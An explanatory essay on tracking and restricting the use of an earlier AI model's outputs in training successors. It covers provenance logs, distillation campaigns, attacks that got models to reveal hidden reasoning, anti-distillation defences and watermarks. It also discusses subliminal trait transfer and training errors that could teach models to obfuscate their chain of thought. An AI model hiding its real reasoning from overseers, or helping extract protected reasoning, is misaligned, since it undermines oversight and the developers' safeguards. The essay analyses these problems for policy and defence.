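Raw reasoning traces are the easiest to record. A log of them would hold the exact model version, the prompt, the token count, the date, the person or program that made the request, and every training run that later used the text. It could also hold a hash of each trace, which changes if anyone alters a single character of the trace. At 32 bytes each, a billion hashes take 32 gigabytes. An auditor could hash the successor's training data and look for matches without reading any of the text, and the company wouldn't have to keep a labelled store of traces worth stealing.

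Anthropic already runs a related check on its customers. Its developer service returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer sends it back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the service now checks that the reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can have Claude read it again. A company can therefore tie reasoning traces to their origin automatically and at scale, although this check only limits where Claude will read a trace and doesn't control what anyone trains on.

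If somebody changes even one word of a trace, its hash changes, so the auditor would have to search for similar passages, which is slower and produces false matches. A dishonest company could also leave some runs out of the log. An auditor could look for gaps by comparing the log with the chips' workload. If the chips generated 10 trillion tokens and the log accounts for 8 trillion, the company would have to explain the missing 2 trillion.

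Edited data needs a longer record that includes the original trace, every model or person that changed it, and the version that reached the training set. Filtered data is harder to track because people may have written all of the text. If a model reads 100 million web pages and keeps the best 10 million, nothing in the pages shows that a model chose them. The log would need the filter's exact version, its instructions and its score for every page, including the 90 million it rejected. An auditor could then run the same filter on a few thousand pages and compare the scores, provided the company had kept the rejected pages. Some data has no record at all, because people post AI-written text online and companies collect it with other web text.

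For practice tasks and graders, the log would record each one's author and code, the number of attempts it scored and the training runs that used it. Companies already control training at this level. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and that some will stay paused until staff can review them by hand. An outside auditor could do a similar review, though reviewing thousands of environments would be slow. The log could not trace the effects of these tasks and graders inside the successor. A grader's text need not enter the training data, because the grader only determines which of the successor's own attempts become more likely. A search of those attempts would find nothing that the earlier model wrote.

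Code has the best existing records. Companies keep a history of every change to their software, and they could record which model and session produced each change so that an auditor could check. But the history gets harder to interpret with every later edit. If a model writes a 100-line program for loading data, staff rewrite 60 lines and a second model rewrites 20 more, it is unclear whether the program still counts as the first model's output. Removing the program is also harder than removing a document, because the successor can't train until somebody writes a replacement.

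Ideas that people take from a model's outputs are very hard to trace. Suppose a researcher asks a model why a training run became unstable, reads ten suggestions and a month later tries something like the fourth. The log would record the conversation, but to find out whether it led to the change, an auditor could only interview the researcher, who may not remember where the idea came from. Software companies that need to prove independence sometimes use a clean room, in which the people writing a new program never see the old one. To do the same, an AI company would have to keep everyone who designs the successor away from the earlier model, which would be restricting the model's use rather than tracking its outputs.

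### Mistakes inside a company

A company can accidentally break its own rule. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises training errors at Anthropic that affected Claude's chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. Training that rewards or penalises what a model writes in its trace can teach it to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research warns that if Anthropic uses the affected models' traces to start off the reasoning of future models, those future models could partly inherit the obfuscation.

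The rule failed more than once in this case, even though nobody was trying to get around it. A ban on training on any of an earlier model's outputs would cover far more material and many more teams. The episode is also a good reason to keep provenance records even without a ban, because a company that knows which traces came from an affected model can leave them out of the next model's training data.

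### Outsiders who train on public outputs

A company has no access to another company's training pipeline, so it can only restrict what its own models reveal, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. In 2026 the leading American companies disclosed how much of their output competitors had been collecting for distillation. The counts below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

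| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
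| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

These totals include more than stolen traces. Most of the three million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June went into cleaning data Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests. DeepSeek had it grade answers for reinforcement learning, SenseTime had it write the software for a distillation pipeline, and Alibaba used it in research on model architecture. Together, these companies took all five kinds of output.

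According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the OpenAI usage policies that took effect on November 20 forbid anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using them or their outputs to create training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data. The ban also covers people who do this work for someone else and train nothing themselves.

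Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies through account metadata, internet addresses and shared infrastructure. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But some of SenseTime's data came from vendors that had saved other people's conversations with Claude. Most of those conversations were ordinary customer use, and all of them would have looked that way to Anthropic.

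The accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest in them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use them to argue for controls on chip exports. Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, support the main claim in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, published in September 2026. It names six companies, five of which Anthropic had also named. The advisory's details are less reliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025.

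How much the companies gained is also uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much compute is available for training. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

### Hiding the reasoning

The main defence is to show users a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full trace secret. In a test by Anthropic, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much this gap matters depends on the student's score before training. If that was 60%, training on summaries still provided 11.8 of the 20.4 points gained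 by training on full traces.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment with cybersecurity skills. An Astra-class model did programming and defensive security work, and OpenAI trained two copies of another model on records of that work, one on records with summaries and the other on records with full traces. After giving both copies a little reinforcement learning, OpenAI ran them on tests that included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI varied how much each copy could reason, measured in tokens weighted by type.

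| Test | Reasoning limit in weighted tokens | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better when it could reason at length and worse on ExploitBench under the tight limit. In this experiment, the student learned a way of reasoning from the raw traces that helped only when it could use a lot of inference compute, so a cap on its inference would have removed the advantage. A company could impose such a cap on its own successor model but not on a competitor's. One experiment with two tests is weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI plans to repeat the work with other students and training procedures.

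Hiding a model's reasoning helps only if users can't extract it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to do so that began in early July 2026. The operators got models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking the encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes the response, which combines training the models to refuse, automatically checking requests and answers, and investigating groups of accounts.

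日本時事新聞 reports that AI attackers in OpenAI's tests recovered the reasoning behind a model's earlier answers 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the defences changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Even a low success rate can produce many successes if there are enough attempts. Over two days in July, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests of this kind, which would produce 32 successes at a rate of 0.2%.

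Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods reduce the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. After that reduction, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still yield between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges.

Some of the cost of this protection falls on legitimate customers. Developers whose programs shorten or rewrite earlier parts of a conversation may lose the model's previous reasoning, and repeating it takes more time and money. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests and that the company charges for the requests it blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests would be wrongly blocked. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue, covering trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. A company with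 weaker finances or fewer scruples might keep them as customers.

### Altered outputs and watermarks

A company could also give outsiders the text but make it less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how a model chooses its tokens so that a student model trained on them learns less. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) has a small model remove the self-talk from the teacher model's reasoning and reorder its intermediate conclusions. People can still follow the rewritten reasoning, and it gives them more than a brief summary would, but students of different sizes learned less from it. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' experiments, in which models trained on reasoning without the usual "wait" and "maybe" became worse at mathematics.

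*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) argues that leading methods of this type are impractical because they also make the teacher considerably worse. The American agencies recommend a narrower version, in which companies subtly alter only the responses to suspected distillers. Most customers would be unaffected, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues write in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a defence can also look effective immediately after distillation but fail once the student is trained further.

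Watermarks instead put a statistical pattern into the teacher's outputs that a student picks up, so that the teacher's owner can later detect it in the student. The method in the trace-rewriting paper is meant to do this as well as spoil the training. According to the paper, most earlier watermarks had a false-alarm rate high enough for an accused company to deny the accusation. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about two of 200 models that were not trained on the teacher's outputs.

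A reliable watermark would also help an auditor check a company's own successor model, because the auditor could test the finished model without relying on the company's log. But the company would have to keep the watermark on during internal use, and the auditor would need a way to verify that.

### What a 95% filter lets through

Where records are missing, a company would need a filter that recognises barred text. Suppose a million barred traces are mixed into a successor's training data and a filter catches 95% of them, leaving 50,000. In the first phase of SD-Zero (He et al.), 6,000 selected traces were enough to improve two small models. To let fewer than 6,000 through, the filter would have to catch more than 99.4%.

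The comparison is only suggestive. In that first phase, the SD-Zero models trained only on correct traces, whereas the 50,000 might include many wrong or repetitive ones and make up only 0.5% of a set of 10 million examples. A frontier model may also gain less than a small one from the same text, because it can already do more of what the text teaches. On the other hand, a filter will tend to miss the traces that people or other models have edited most, and careful editing may have made those traces better training material.

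A stricter filter also discards more human-written text. If the million traces are mixed with 99 million human-written documents and the filter wrongly flags 1% of those, the company loses 990,000 human documents to remove 950,000 traces. A company can label its own model's outputs as they are generated, which is much easier than recognising them later.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

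A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher even when no reader would find that trait in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests. They then train a student on those answers and ask it about animals. In the best-known version, the answers are only sequences of numbers, but the student still becomes more likely to choose the animal the teacher was told to love.

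The change can be large. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favored wolves. The share of the trained model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the model's standard instructions.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A copy of the model trained to imitate those numbers develops a similar shift, which also affects what it writes about owls. Cancelling the shift in the original model while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect, and cancelling it in the trained copy removed more than half. Another model represents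 owls differently, so the same numbers don't produce the same preference in it.

Blank and colleagues found the same mechanism when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased text instead of number sequences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also become more likely to express traits related to the teacher's. In one variant, the teacher writes nothing, and researchers select existing examples by how well they agree with the teacher's instructed preference. If selection is enough to pass on a trait, human-written text that a model has filtered needs a provenance record as much as model-written text does.

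There are good reasons to doubt that subliminal learning is common in the training of frontier models. Nief and colleagues produced it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. Blank and colleagues agree that it needed this kind of limited training. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains models.

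The effect depends on a shared starting model, so it is mainly a concern when a company trains its own successor models. A company that updates a model several times after one pretraining run reuses the same base, while an outside distiller usually starts from a different one. A new pretraining run should also make inheritance less likely. Most of the evidence is about preferences, so it gives little reason to think that a model could acquire skill at hard mathematics from filtered lists of numbers.

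Screening training data does not guarantee a safe student, so an auditor may also want to examine the student itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits of this kind from the LoRA changes to a student's weights, without access to the training data.

### What a bar would cost

A ban on all use of an earlier model's outputs would stop much of a leading company's ordinary work, because AI now writes most of its code. Before it could start training the successor, the company would have to replace the code in its training pipeline or show that a person wrote each piece. It would also lose model-written bug fixes that make training more reliable without making the successor more capable.

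A full bar on training with model outputs would exclude some that make models safer. OpenAI trains its models on past successful attacks so that they refuse requests for their hidden reasoning but still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. If any of those attacks came from AI attackers like the ones in OpenAI's tests, the bar would forbid this training. It would also rule out model-written examples of honest behaviour and model-written graders that penalise cheating. A successor trained without these might be less capable but also harder to trust.

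An exception for safety outputs would avoid this if people could agree on what it covers. A company could define safety outputs by their purpose and record which team asked for each one and why. Staff could apply that rule easily, but it would let through outputs like the safety team's 10,000 programming tasks in the earlier example, which would also teach a successor to program.

Judging outputs by content doesn't work much better. In OpenAI's experiment, the teacher did programming and defensive security work, but the students' scores measured how well they could exploit software. Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can help a developer reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. A reviewer could read every trace, find nothing dangerous and still approve data that made the successor more dangerous. *Thoughts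 on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the border between frontier model development and other AI research, including much safety research, "extremely blurry". It also predicts that any classifier enforcing that border will flag too much.

A rule based on the data's effect is more promising. The company would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would get the proposed safety data, and compare them on tests of dangerous skills. If the difference stayed below a set threshold, the data would be allowed. An auditor could repeat the comparison, and nobody would have to judge motives. But each data set would need its own training run, so the method suits large collections rather than single pieces of code, and it can't be applied to ideas. The threshold would also have to cover the combined effect of all the data sets, because 20 that each add half a point could together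 add ten points.

The comparison would also need a large inference budget. On ExploitBench, OpenAI's full traces produced a more capable student than the summaries did when tested at 520,000 tokens, but a test at 16,000 tokens would have made the full traces look less dangerous.
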